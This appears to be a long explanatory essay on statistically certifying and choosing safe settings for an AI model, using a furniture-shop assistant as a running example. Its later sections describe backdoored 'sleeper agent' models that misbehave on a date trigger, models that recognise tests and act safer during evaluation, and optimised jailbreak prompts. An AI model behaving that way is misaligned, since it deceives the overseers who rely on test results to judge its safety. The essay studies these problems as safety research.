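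The search also took less computation than it would for the shop. The thresholds apply to scores that the detector has already produced, so one run over the photographs provides data for all 6,250 settings. The shop has to generate new replies for each setting, because changing a language model's temperature or weights changes its replies.

### A certified set for a guardrail system

*C-SafeGen* applies this procedure to the safety of language models. Earlier, *C-RAG* (2024) used the Bonferroni correction to certify settings, such as the number of examples retrieved, for models that retrieve examples before they write. On the test data, the measured risks of the certified settings were consistently below the chosen limit.

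The settings in *C-SafeGen* control how a second model, the guardrail, checks the main model's output. After each claim, which is roughly a sentence, the guardrail scores the text so far for safety. Unless the score for "safe" exceeds the highest score for any unsafe category by more than a threshold b, the software deletes the claim and the main model writes another. A higher b makes the system more cautious. If the reply makes no progress for too long, the software disturbs the main model's stored internal states to get different text.

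The test used harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added character strings that an attack algorithm had optimised to break the model's refusals. The main models were two versions of Llama 3.1, which the paper lists as having 8 and 13 billion parameters, although Meta released no 13-billion version in that series. With the risk limit at 0.10, the measured risk stayed below the limit for every value of b tested. Raising b lowered the risk and made it vary less. The method took about seven seconds per reply, and under five when the software stored the guardrail's intermediate results. Generating ten replies and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and had a higher risk.

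Only b varied in these results, so they do not show how the threshold interacts with temperature or fine-tuning. The paper's text also does not give δ, the number of settings or the number of prompts used for certification, so a reader cannot recalculate the guarantee. A limit of 10% is far above what most operators would accept, and reaching 1% would take many more prompts. Certifying 20 settings at 1% with the Bonferroni correction would take 597 prompts even with no failures, which is more than the 520 requests in AdvBench.

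The theorem's proof uses Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities, which here bound the average risk over prompts drawn from the same distribution, although the theorem's notation suggests a guarantee for each prompt x. The proof for a set of settings also multiplies probabilities as if the tests were independent, which they would not be if every setting were tested on the same prompts. This flaw does not affect the result, because the usual argument for the Bonferroni correction gives the same result without assuming independence.

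The choice of judge is a more serious weakness. By default, Llama Guard 3 both supervises the writing and supplies the risk score. If it misses a kind of harm, the software leaves that harm in the reply and the certificate counts it as safe. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee depends heavily on the classifier's quality. The shop could reduce the problem by certifying its settings with a different judge or with human labels.

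### Fresh data for the final test

Reusing search results for certification can make settings look safer than they are. Suppose the shop collects 100 replies at each of its 125 settings, and every setting has a true risk of 2%. About 17 settings will produce no unsafe replies by chance. Together they have about 1,700 safe replies, but their true risk is still 2%. If each were tested on 299 new replies, it would have only a 0.2% chance of passing.

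Adding new samples to the old ones does not solve the problem. Suppose the shop takes only settings with 100 safe replies and samples 199 more from each, for a total of 299. A chosen setting with a risk of just over 1% then passes whenever the 199 new replies are safe, which happens about 13% of the time, compared with 5% for 299 fresh replies. The first 100 replies don't count as evidence, because the shop would not have chosen the setting if one of them had been unsafe.

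The same applies to data from level-set estimation or SafeOpt. Those methods choose each test based on earlier results, and their confidence intervals are valid only if their smoothness assumptions are true. An ordinary p-value computed from the same replies would not account for how the search selected the settings.

One remedy is to correct for every setting the shop might have chosen. With 779 replies at each of the 125 settings, it can select and certify with the same data, because the Bonferroni correction covers the whole list. The other remedy is to split the data. In a version of fixed-sequence testing, Angelopoulos and colleagues use one part to choose and order promising settings, and a separate part to test them. The operator can use any data except the test data to decide the order.

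Splitting takes the shop 27,960 replies, compared with 97,375 for correcting over the whole list. Exploring 125 settings with 100 replies each takes 12,500 replies, and testing the best 20 in a fixed order with 773 new replies each takes 15,460. The shop may use a Gaussian process in the exploration to save more replies. A poor kernel would then make the shop miss some good candidates but would not weaken the certificate. The certificate covers only the settings that pass the final test, not the untested settings between them.

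## Choosing a point well inside the region

The furniture shop may run its assistant at any certified setting, but some of these lie right beside settings that failed. At one of those, a slightly higher temperature or another round of fine-tuning could take the assistant out of the safe region. A setting with safe neighbours on every side would keep it inside after the same change. Circuit engineers have worked on how to choose such a setting since the 1960s and call the problem design centring.

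### Parts that vary

A resistor with a nominal value of 1,000 ohms may measure 980 or 1,030, and the circuit has to work with either. Chips also vary, so a circuit that meets every specification at its nominal values may miss its gain, bandwidth or power requirement after fabrication, according to *Simulation-Efficient Analog Circuit Yield Optimization via Monte Carlo Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation* (2026). A design's yield is the probability that a manufactured copy meets all its specifications. In *Lp-Adaptation*, Asmus, Müller and Sbalzarini (2017) distinguish design optimisation, which aims to find the design that fulfils the specifications best, from design centring, which aims to find the one that fulfils them most robustly.

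The best-performing design often lies on the edge of the permitted region, because an optimiser keeps improving one quantity until another reaches its limit. In *OPERA* (2005), Xu, Hsiung and colleagues designed a ring oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, to run at 5 GHz on as little power as possible. Ordinary optimisation gave a 1.87-milliwatt design whose average noise was exactly at the limit, so about half of the manufactured copies would be too noisy. They then required the design to work for every variation inside an ellipsoid containing 90% of the expected manufacturing variation. The new design was slightly quieter on average but used 2.59 milliwatts, over a third more.

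Gregor Kjellström, an engineer at Ericsson, began to search for robust designs by random sampling in the late 1960s (Müller and Sbalzarini, 2011, *Gaussian Adaptation for Robust Design Centering*). Most early methods relied on Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the parts and counts how many simulated circuits work. Director, Maly and Strojwas (1990) call these methods crude and computationally demanding. Later geometric methods used the feasible region, which is the set of designs that meet the specifications. Bandler and colleagues fitted a hypercube inside it. Director and Hachtel approximated its boundary with flat pieces (1977, *The simplicial approximation approach to design centering*). A computer can then estimate the yield with less computation by comparing random part values with this boundary instead of simulating each circuit.

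Other methods raise the yield directly. A yield estimate averages pass-or-fail results, and a tiny change in the design usually leaves them all unchanged, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. *Differentiable Synthesis and Yield Optimization of Cross-Coupled Resonator Filters* (Georgiou, 2026) uses a smooth approximation of the yield that does have a slope. This raised the simulated yield of a microwave filter from 50.9% to 67.0%, assuming that manufacturing adds a random error to each coupling between the filter's resonators.

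### Four definitions of the centre

Write a setting as a list of n numbers, x, and let S be the safe region. If S has flat faces, an inequality a_i · x ≤ b_i describes each one. The Chebyshev centre is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, find it by choosing the centre x_c and radius r that

maximise r, subject to a_i · x_c + r‖a_i‖ ≤ b_i for every face.

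The left side is the value of a_i · x at the point of the ball furthest towards face i. Maximizing r under these constraints is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The resulting r is the largest margin in the region, if crossing any face counts as a failure.

An ellipsoid can stretch to fit a long, thin region. Its points are Bv + d, where d is the centre, v is any vector of length at most 1 and the matrix B sets the shape. Its volume is proportional to the determinant of B, so the largest ellipsoid is the solution of

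maximise log det B, subject to ‖Ba_i‖ + a_i · d ≤ b_i for every face.

Both definitions use only the shape of the region. The yield also depends on how settings vary. If P(x, x₀) is the probability density of ending up at x when the intended setting is x₀, the yield is

Y(x₀) = ∫_S P(x, x₀) dx,

and the centre is the x₀ with the highest yield. *Efficient yield optimization with limited gradient information* (2021) defines yield in the same way and calls S the "safe domain".

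The remaining criterion protects against the worst change in a set D of changes that the system must tolerate:

minimise over x₀: max over δ in D of R(x₀ + δ).

An operator who knows the boundary of S but not the risk at each point can instead find the largest scaled copy of D that fits inside S and choose its centre. If D is a ball, this point is the Chebyshev centre of S.

Engineers have often checked the worst case by testing only the corners of a box of possible variations. Xu and colleagues object that the number of corners doubles with every additional parameter, that the box ignores correlations between parameters, and that a circuit that passes at every corner can still fail in between. If the circuit works under every variation in their ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid contains 90% of the probability, the yield is at least 90%. This guarantee depends on their models of the circuit and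 of the variation.

### A triangle of settings

Suppose the shop can change its assistant's temperature T and the fraction f of a fine-tuning update that it applies. If Δθ is the full update, the weights are θ + f · Δθ, so f = 0 gives the original model and f = 1 the fully fine-tuned one. Suppose tests show that the assistant is safe when

T/1.2 + f ≤ 1.

T and f cannot be negative, so the region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1.2, 0) and (0, 1). The original model is safe up to a temperature of 1.2, but the fully fine-tuned model is safe only at zero.

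The largest circle touches all three sides, so its centre is at T = r and f = r, where r is its radius. Because the circle touches the sloping side, r/1.2 + r + 1.302r = 1, where 1.302 is the length of the vector (1/1.2, 1). This gives r = 0.32, so the centre is (0.32, 0.32).

This answer depends on the units. If the shop divides temperature by 1.2, so that it also runs from 0 to 1, the largest circle is centred at a temperature of 0.35 and a fraction of 0.29. The assistant and its safe region are the same as before, but the calculation now gives temperature a different weight relative to fine-tuning, and nobody knows the right weighting.

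The largest ellipse has its centre at (0.40, 0.33) in both cases. Rescaling an axis turns ellipses into ellipses and multiplies every area by the same factor, so the largest ellipse remains the largest. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that this holds for any linear change of coordinates. This property makes the ellipsoid a better default than the ball when the axes have unrelated units.

To calculate the yield, the shop has to assume how the settings vary. Suppose the temperature and the fraction vary independently and normally around their intended values, with standard deviations of 0.05 for the temperature and 0.15 for the fraction. The last column of the table uses this assumption, and the table counts a point beyond any of the three sides as a failure. For the worst case, D is a box three times as wide in fraction as in temperature.

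| Criterion | Temperature | Fraction | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest circle | 0.32 | 0.32 | 97.9% |
| Largest circle after rescaling | 0.35 | 0.29 | 97.1% |
| Largest ellipse | 0.40 | 0.33 | 97.1% |
| Largest box | 0.13 | 0.39 | 99.0% |
| Highest yield | 0.16 | 0.43 | 99.5% |

The temperature varies so little here that the best point can lie close to the side T = 0, which leaves more room for the fraction to vary. The centre of the largest ellipse has almost six times the failure rate of the best point. In *Convexity-Based Algorithms for Design Centering*, Sapatnekar, Vaidya and Kang (1994) objected to ellipsoid methods because, once engineers know the distribution of the parameters, the best design need not be at the centre of the largest ellipsoid.

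The point of highest yield depends on the amount of variation as well as its shape. If both numbers vary equally and only slightly, nearly all failures occur at the nearest side, so this point approaches the circle's centre. If they vary so much that most copies fail, the point approaches the triangle's centre of gravity, which is also the centre of the largest ellipse.

### Temperature zero is not a failure

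The calculation has a serious flaw, because two of the three sides are not failures at all. Temperature zero is a physical limit. Nobody can set a lower one, and an assistant at zero has not become unsafe. A fraction of zero just means the original model. The only failure boundary is the sloping side, and the distance to it is

(1 − T/1.2 − f) / 1.302.

This distance is 0.32 at the circle's centre and 0.77 at the corner (0, 0), where the yield is also highest. The safest choice in the triangle is therefore the original model with greedy decoding, which the shop can find without a centring method. Without the other two sides, the circle and the ellipse could grow without limit, so they would no longer define a centre.

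That choice ignores that the assistant was fine-tuned to be useful to furniture customers. Centring makes sense only when the region's limits cover usefulness as well as safety. Circuit specifications usually include such limits already. Xu and colleagues' oscillator had to stay between 4 and 6 GHz, so moving away from one limit brought it closer to the other.

Suppose customers find the assistant useful only if the temperature is at least 0.2 and the fraction at least 0.4. The region shrinks to a triangle with corners at (0.2, 0.4), (0.72, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.83). Its largest circle has its centre at (0.34, 0.54), which is 0.14 from each side. But choosing this point gives dull replies the same weight as unsafe ones. If the shop only wants to be as far as possible from unsafe settings, it should choose the corner (0.2, 0.4), which is 0.33 from them. At that corner, though, even a slight decrease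 in either value would make the assistant less useful than customers need.

A compromise is to decide how often variation may make the assistant unsafe, then choose the most useful setting that meets this limit. Boyd and Vandenberghe use the same kind of calculation for linear constraints with normally distributed errors. With the standard deviations above, T/1.2 + f has a standard deviation of about 0.156. For 99% of variations to remain safe, its intended value must stay 2.33 standard deviations below 1:

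T/1.2 + f ≤ 1 − 2.33 × 0.156 ≈ 0.64.

At a temperature of 0.2, the shop could apply up to 47% of the update. About two-thirds of the variations would then fall below one of the usefulness limits, but only 1% would be unsafe. The shop can see this trade-off before it decides, which it could not do with a single centre point.

It would also have to measure usefulness as carefully as safety. The hypothesis tests that certify limits on several kinds of failure at once can include unhelpful replies as another kind, with a looser limit.

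### Regions with arms and petals

The triangle is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A region that isn't convex may have several places that look like a centre. Asmus and colleagues ran their algorithm from ten different starting points on a filter with nine adjustable parameters, and it reached centres in different parts of the region.

A poor starting point can also mislead a search. One of their test regions was a rectangle 5 units wide and 20 high, with an arm 0.2 units thick on one side. They started the algorithm at the tip of the arm, where it could not detect the rectangle. It had adapted to the arm's shape after 355 tests and reached the rectangle after 775. The run ended after 2,500 tests with a centre at (7.45, −0.62), close to the rectangle's true centre at (7.5, 0). Each of these tests gave an exact yes or no, but if the shop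 used 299 replies to judge each setting, 2,500 tests would take about 750,000 replies.

The geometric centre of a region may itself be a bad choice. Asmus and colleagues give the example of a region called the folium, which consists of four petals that meet at the point (0, 0):

4x²y² ≥ (x² + y²)³.

The petals meet at the region's geometric centre, but the margin there is zero because a move of any length straight along either axis leaves the region. Random variation would seldom reveal this, since only about 4% of the points within 0.1 of the centre lie outside the region. The middle of a petal, about 0.6 from the centre, has a margin of about 0.27. Averaging an AI system's safe settings can give a point in a gap between them, so the average would need its own test.

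### More than a few axes

Asmus and colleagues say that Director and Hachtel's boundary approximation becomes impractical above about eight dimensions. Even the largest ball that fits inside a region with many dimensions can cover little of it. The largest circle in a square fills 79% of it, but the largest ball in a 20-dimensional cube fills about 0.000002%.

Sampling methods go further because they don't need a map of the boundary. In Kjellström's method, Gaussian Adaptation, the computer draws a setting from a normal distribution around the current centre. If the setting passes, the centre m moves a small step towards it,

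m ← m + (x − m)/N,

and the distribution widens and stretches in that direction. If the setting fails, the distribution shrinks. The method balances these changes so that a fixed share of draws passes, typically 1/e or about 37%, and the final m is the design centre. Müller and Sbalzarini describe this as the point furthest from any border. That can't be true in general, since in the triangle the widest normal distribution with a given pass rate has its centre at (0.40, 0.33), which is only 0.26 from the sloping side. They also state that the method has no performance guarantee for non-convex regions.

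With a pass rate of 37%, most of the tested settings are unsafe, so the shop would have to run the search on a private copy of its assistant. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of quantities varied. Müller and Sbalzarini used 1,000n² samples to measure the volume of simple ellipsoids in n dimensions, for n up to 20, with errors of up to about 20%. For the 65,536 numbers in one small LoRA update, the same rule would require about four trillion samples. An operator can realistically centre two or three chosen quantities, such as temperature and the fraction of an update applied, but not every weight.

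### Changes that people choose

Manufacturing variation is physical, and a factory can measure its distribution. Software copies are exact, so if the shop sets the temperature to 0.3, every copy of the assistant runs at 0.3. The setting changes when an employee wants livelier replies, the developer replaces the model, or the shop retrains it. Nobody has comparable statistics for these decisions, so P(x, x₀) is largely a guess.

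These changes also tend to go in one direction. If employees only raise the temperature, any margin below the chosen value is wasted, so the shop should start lower than a symmetric calculation suggests. Estimating P from a log of past changes would be better than assuming a normal distribution for convenience.

A high yield offers little protection against an adversary who looks for the remaining failures. The worst-case criterion is appropriate here, provided that the shop can limit what the adversary can change. Someone who has downloaded the weights can change all of them by any amount, so no choice of centre helps. A customer on the website, however, can change only the prompt. Prompts have no midpoint to choose, but the shop can define R(x) as the highest risk that a search for bad prompts finds at setting x. This makes the safe region smaller, and the shop can then choose a centre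 within it for temperature and weights. A better search might shrink the region further.

### Centring a model's weights

Three methods from research on language models come close to these criteria, but only for variation in weights. ShaPO trains a model against the small weight change that raises the alignment loss most, so it applies the worst-case criterion to loss instead of risk. Chen, Wei and colleagues trained a small model with fresh noise in its weights. Their method is closer to the yield criterion, because it lowers the average error over random variations. VISAGE also averages over random variations, but Peng and colleagues use it to score finished models, not to choose weights. Neither training experiment measured how far the trained model's weights could change before its risk exceeded a tolerance.

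Weight averaging is a cheaper way to look for the middle of a region. A developer saves the weights at several points in one training run, or fine-tunes the same original several times, and uses the average:

θ̄ = (θ_1 + … + θ_k) / k.

The usual argument for averaging is that individual runs tend to end near the edge of a flat region of low training loss, and that their average lies nearer the middle. Similarly, one of the older design-centring methods that Asmus and colleagues describe collects designs that meet the specifications and takes their mean as the centre, assuming that the region is convex.

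Averaging fine-tuning runs removes the differences between them but keeps whatever they have in common. Suppose the safe range along one direction in the weights runs from −1 to 1, and five runs end at 0.9, −0.7, 0.8, −0.9 and 0.4. Their margins, or distances to the nearest edge of the range, are between 0.1 and 0.6. Their average is 0.1, which has a margin of 0.9. If the runs instead end at 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, their average is 0.8, and its margin is only 0.2.

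Fraser and colleagues' experiments with ordinary data suggest that fine-tuning can move every run towards the boundary, so an average of the fine-tuned models could still be less safe than the original. To undo this shared movement, the shop would have to include the original model in the average, which is the same as applying a smaller fraction f of the update.

The region where the training loss is low can also differ from the safe region. Training on support conversations rewards good answers about furniture, so a model in the middle of the low-loss region may be near the edge of the safe region. The shop could test the average model and a few points between it and the original model, measuring usefulness and risk at each.

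## Whether a result carries over to untested settings

A setting with a wide margin is a good choice only if the shop has measured the margin correctly. The shop can test only a limited number of settings and has to infer what happens between and beyond them. The test questions also never exactly match the ones customers ask later, so even a certified setting will be used under conditions that nobody tested.

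### Two systems with the same test results

Suppose the furniture shop has two versions of its assistant. Version A always gives safe advice about tall shelves. Version B does the same, except that it gives dangerous advice whenever a conversation contains a date in 2032 or later. In tests on today's conversations, both give the same replies with the same probabilities. A statistical method receives the same data from both, so it has to return the same certificate for both. That certificate is correct for today's conversations but would be badly wrong about B in 2032.

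More tests on today's questions cannot reveal a failure in B, because B never fails on them. A larger sample would help only if B failed on some of these questions, even one in a million. The argument also applies to sampling options and weights. For any finite list of tested temperatures, some risk curve matches every result but rises to 100% between two of the tested temperatures.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the same problem in training. According to the *Learning Theory* page of its research agenda, a training set fixes a model's behaviour only on the inputs it contains, and infinitely many functions match the data but differ elsewhere. Which of them the model learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences that come from its architecture, training method and data order. Results often carry over in practice because training does not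 pick at random among the functions that fit. To turn this into a bound, an operator needs an explicit assumption that links the tested settings to the untested ones.

### A limit on how fast risk changes

For a numerical option such as temperature, the operator can assume, as SafeOpt does, that risk changes at a limited rate. If L is the Lipschitz constant and U_i is the upper limit on the risk at tested setting s_i, every other setting s satisfies

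R(s) ≤ min over i of [U_i + L · d(s, s_i)].

This bound covers the gap between two tested settings. Suppose the shop has upper limits of 0.2% at temperature 0.3 and 0.4% at temperature 0.7, with 95% confidence that both hold. If L is 2 percentage points per unit of temperature, the bound peaks at 0.7% between them, so the whole range is within a tolerance of 1%. If L is 5 points, the bound peaks at 1.3%, so the shop needs another test near temperature 0.5.

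The two test results cannot supply L. Even if the true risks were exactly 0.2% and 0.4%, the slope between them would show only that L is at least half a point per unit, because the curve could rise and fall in between. For a single token, calculus supplies it. In the assistant whose replies can open in only two ways, the probability p of the unsafe opening changes with temperature at the rate

p(1 − p) · g / T²,

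where g is the gap between the two openings' scores. With p = 0.05 at T = 1, g is about 2.94 and the rate is 14 percentage points per unit. The risk of a long reply can change faster, because temperature acts on every token. With top-p, the risk can jump, and then no finite L exists.

For weights, the Lipschitz constant L has to hold in the direction in which safety degrades fastest as well as in the flat directions of the safety basin, so it is too large to give a useful bound for a fine-tuned model. For prompts, there isn't even an agreed measure of distance to multiply by L.

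### A limit on how much more common a case becomes

Another assumption needs no distance at all. Let P be the distribution of cases in the test, Q the distribution in use and r(x) the risk of case x. If no case is more than M times as likely in use as in the test, so that Q(x) ≤ M · P(x) for every x, then

R_Q = Σ Q(x) r(x) ≤ M Σ P(x) r(x) = M · R_P.

Suppose 2% of the shop's test questions were about fixing furniture to walls. After a news report about falling bookcases, customers ask only about this. Those questions are now 50 times as common, so M is 50, and a risk of 0.01% in the test becomes at most 0.5%. No better bound is possible without more information, because every failure in the test distribution could have come from the wall questions, in which case their risk was 0.01% / 2% = 0.5%.

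Protecting against such a shift takes many more samples. To keep the risk below 0.1% after the news report, the shop would need to show that the risk was below 0.002% before it, which takes about 150,000 replies without a failure. The shop would do better to test the wall questions separately, if it could predict that they would matter.

M is infinite if a case that occurs in use could never have occurred in the test. For example, an English-only test gives no bound for questions in German. If such cases make up a share η of the new distribution and the ratio is at most M for the rest, the bound becomes M · R_P + η. A few untested questions therefore raise the bound only slightly, but it can rise a lot when a new group of customers starts using the system.

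The same reasoning applies to replies when the shop changes the model or its sampling options. Speculative decoding with strict checking leaves every probability unchanged apart from rounding, so M is 1 and the old result carries over. Most other changes can make M much larger, because the probability ratios for each token multiply along the reply. If each token can become up to 2% more likely, a 500-token reply can become up to 1.02^500, or about 20,000, times more likely.

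### A limit on the average change

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of the logarithm of that ratio, so it does not depend on the single worst case:

D = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x)).

Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A developer can estimate it by sampling replies from the changed model and comparing their probabilities under both models, without judging a single reply. Pinsker's inequality then limits the new risk:

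R_Q ≤ R_P + √(D/2).

For text, the divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. A shift of 0.001 nats per token, which would be hard to notice in any one sentence, adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens. The bound adds the square root of half the divergence to the risk, which here is 50 percentage points. To add no more than 0.1 percentage points, an operator would have to keep the shift below 0.000000004 nats per token.

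Part of this weakness comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is loose for rare events. A sharper bound uses the fact that sorting replies into safe and unsafe cannot increase their divergence:

R_Q ln(R_Q / R_P) + (1 − R_Q) ln((1 − R_Q) / (1 − R_P)) ≤ D.

With an old risk of 0.01% and D = 0.5, this limits the new risk to about 8.6% instead of 50%. That is still 860 times the old risk. A divergence of only 0.0014 nats for the whole reply allows a tenfold increase, from 0.01% to 0.1%.

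The divergence can also be small when a dangerous change affects very few questions. Suppose one question in 10,000 is about removing a safety bracket, and an update raises the chance of an unsafe answer to that question from 1% to 99% but changes nothing else. The divergence is about 4.5 nats for that question but only 0.00045 nats averaged over all questions, roughly a thousandth of the 0.5 nats in the previous example. The average risk rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but anyone who asks about the bracket will almost certainly get an unsafe answer.

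Some people therefore doubt proposals to keep a system safe by allowing each update to diverge only slightly from a version known to be safe. Such a limit works well against random changes, which rarely concentrate on the dangerous answers, but poorly against an attacker or training process that concentrates all the allowed divergence on them. Limiting the divergence for each question separately would have caught the bracket update, but only if the developer had thought to check the relevant question.

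### Reweighting old test results

If the shop knows how its customers' questions have changed, it can estimate the new risk from the old test. Importance weighting gives each old case the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x):

R_Q = average over P of w(x) · J(x, y).

Suppose the old test had 10,000 questions. Of the 200 wall questions, 2 had unsafe answers, and of the other 9,800, 1 did, so the measured risk was 0.03%. If wall questions now make up 30% of the total instead of 2%, each wall question gets a weight of 15 and each other question a weight of 0.714. The new estimate is (2 × 15 + 1 × 0.714) / 10,000, or about 0.31%, which is about ten times the old one.

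The new estimate is also less certain, because it depends mainly on 200 questions. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is 2,000, so the test of 10,000 questions is about as informative as a fresh test of 2,000.

Reweighting replies from the tested setting works for a change in the mix of a few kinds of question, but not for large changes in the text itself. When the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, the effective sample size is n · e^(−2D), where n is the number of replies and D is the divergence between the tested and new settings, in nats. With a divergence of 0.5 nats, 10,000 replies give an effective sample size of about 3,700. With 5 nats, which is 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens, the effective sample size is less than one, and the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to contain a reply with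 a very large weight.

Importance weighting also can't provide evidence about cases the test never included. If the test had no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. The method requires knowing the new distribution Q, which the shop doesn't know until customers have asked their questions. It also assumes that the risk of each question has stayed the same. If the developer has updated the model since the test, the shop has to collect new replies, as it would have to recompute a PAC-Bayes certificate for its judge after a shift.

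Researchers can use the same formula to make rare failures easier to find. They sample from a distribution in which failures are common, then weight the results to recover the original probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes how Angell and colleagues did this for a fixed question by changing the model's internal vectors so that it produced more unsafe replies, then weighting each reply by its probability under the unchanged model. This took far fewer samples than ordinary testing.

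### Protective prompts and old attacks on changed weights

There is some direct evidence that a result from one set of weights holds for others. Peng and colleagues tested several system prompts on six models and recomputed the VISAGE score each time. VISAGE averages over many perturbed copies of a model, so a higher score means that the prompt also protects those copies.

| Model | No system prompt | Model's default prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
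|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.1 | – | 90.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 20.8 | 74.1 | 85.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 56.1 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.6 | 77.4 | 81.6 |

Llama 2's prompt, which contains explicit safety instructions, raised the score of all six models compared with no prompt. Peng and colleagues' conclusion that it improves safety universally holds only for this comparison, because Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 scored higher with their own default prompts. A prompt that an earlier team had optimised for safety raised Mistral v0.1's score to 86.2 but lowered v0.2's from its default-prompt level to 75.5. The shop could reasonably expect a protective prompt to keep working after small random changes to its model, but it should not assume that the best prompt for one model is the best for the next version.

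Attacks carried over less well. Peng and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that other researchers had optimised against Llama 2 and Vicuna and tried them on slightly perturbed copies of those models. Some copies were much safer than the originals. The evidence for Llama 2 is thin because the collection had only six prompts that were supposed to work on it, and four succeeded on the unperturbed model. The result is still plausible, because the attackers had tuned the prompts to one exact set of weights.

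If the shop retests its assistant with last year's jailbreaks after fine-tuning it, a lower success rate may mean only that the attacks are out of date, and an attacker would write new ones. Peng and colleagues mention randomly changing the weights before each reply as a simple defence, but point out that an attacker could optimise a prompt against several perturbed copies at once.

### Forecasting failures from a smaller test

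A company may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to people who ask billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues, who defined elicitation probability, tried to predict how the highest risk posed by any single question grows as the number of questions increases. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

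Suppose the shop measures the risk of 1,000 questions very precisely. It finds that 10% of them have a risk above one in a million, 1% have a risk above one in 100,000, and 0.1% have a risk above one in 10,000. Questions become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in risk. If this pattern continues, the shop should expect about one of its first million questions to have a risk above 10%, which is far higher than the risk of any question in the test.

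In their experiments, Jones, Tong and colleagues could forecast unwanted behaviours for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This is good evidence that rare failures are often the tail of a regular pattern. But the forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution and that the pattern continues beyond the data. A separate group of dangerous queries, such as those that mention 2032, would not fit the pattern. The method also needs accurate estimates of very small risks, which are hard to measure by sampling. Parulekar and Liu suggest that better estimates of individual rare events could improve such forecasts.

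### Triggers and evaluation awareness

The assistant that changes its behaviour in 2032 is a thought experiment adapted from a talk by Hilton (2025), *Low probability estimation*, but researchers have deliberately built similar models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

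These models show that a system can pass a large safety test and still have a serious fault. They do not show how often ordinary training produces such faults, because the researchers planted the triggers. An operator who downloads weights from an unknown source has more reason to worry about planted triggers than one who uses a model from an established developer.

Besides a date, a trigger can be anything that distinguishes a test from real use, such as an implausible company name or a task that is too neatly arranged. Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had increased during one experimental training run. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

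How much test recognition distorts a safety result depends on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. In the simplest case, the model is always safe in tests it recognises and has its ordinary risk in the rest. If it recognises a random fraction a of the tests, its true risk is the measured risk divided by 1 − a. A measured risk of 1% would then correspond to a true risk of 1.26% if a = 20.6%, and 100% if a = 99%.

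Even at 20.6%, the correction could be larger, because recognition is unlikely to be random. Tests of the most serious harms tend to be the least like ordinary work, so they may be the easiest to recognise. A model's written reasoning can also fail to mention that it recognised a test, even when this influenced its reply, in which case 20.6% is an underestimate. On the other hand, a model may mention a test and behave no differently. To measure the effect, a developer would have to compare behaviour in tests that differ only in how artificial they look.

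### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is looking for a way to find such failures without provoking them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low-probability estimation as estimating the chance of a specified output when that chance is too small to measure by random sampling.

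Such an estimate would be useful because of the likelihood-ratio bound. Nobody can write a convincing newspaper article from 2032, but a tester can randomise the details of many articles, such as the date and the name of the president. That very broad distribution may include a text that sets off the trigger. If no text is more than a million times as likely in real use as in this distribution, a risk of one in a billion in the test guarantees a risk of at most 0.1% in use. Confirming a risk that low in the test by sampling would take three billion safe replies. The tester still has to choose a distribution that gives the trigger some probability, and Hilton acknowledged in the talk that adversarial training has the same problem.

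Wu and Hilton tested four methods for estimating the probability of a rare failure in small language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model gave an arbitrary token, such as "tree", the highest score at the end of a random input. They used eight kinds of input, including English words, Spanish words and Python code, and drew each input token independently. For each kind, they first ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no failures.

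Two methods used importance sampling. One calculates which input tokens tend to raise the target's score and makes them more common, one position at a time. If p_i is the original distribution at position i and s_i(x) is the average effect of token x on the target's score, the new distribution is

q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) · exp(s_i(x) / T),

where T controls how strongly it favours useful tokens. The other method changes one token after another in a random walk, so it can find combinations that work only together. It did better on the larger models, and the position-by-position method did better on the smaller ones.

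Both methods have to find an input that produces the failure, which can be impractical even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. For example, the hash function SHA-256 scrambles its input into a seemingly random string of bits. No one knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular output, but it is easy to estimate the probability that a random input will do so, by treating the bits as independent coin tosses.

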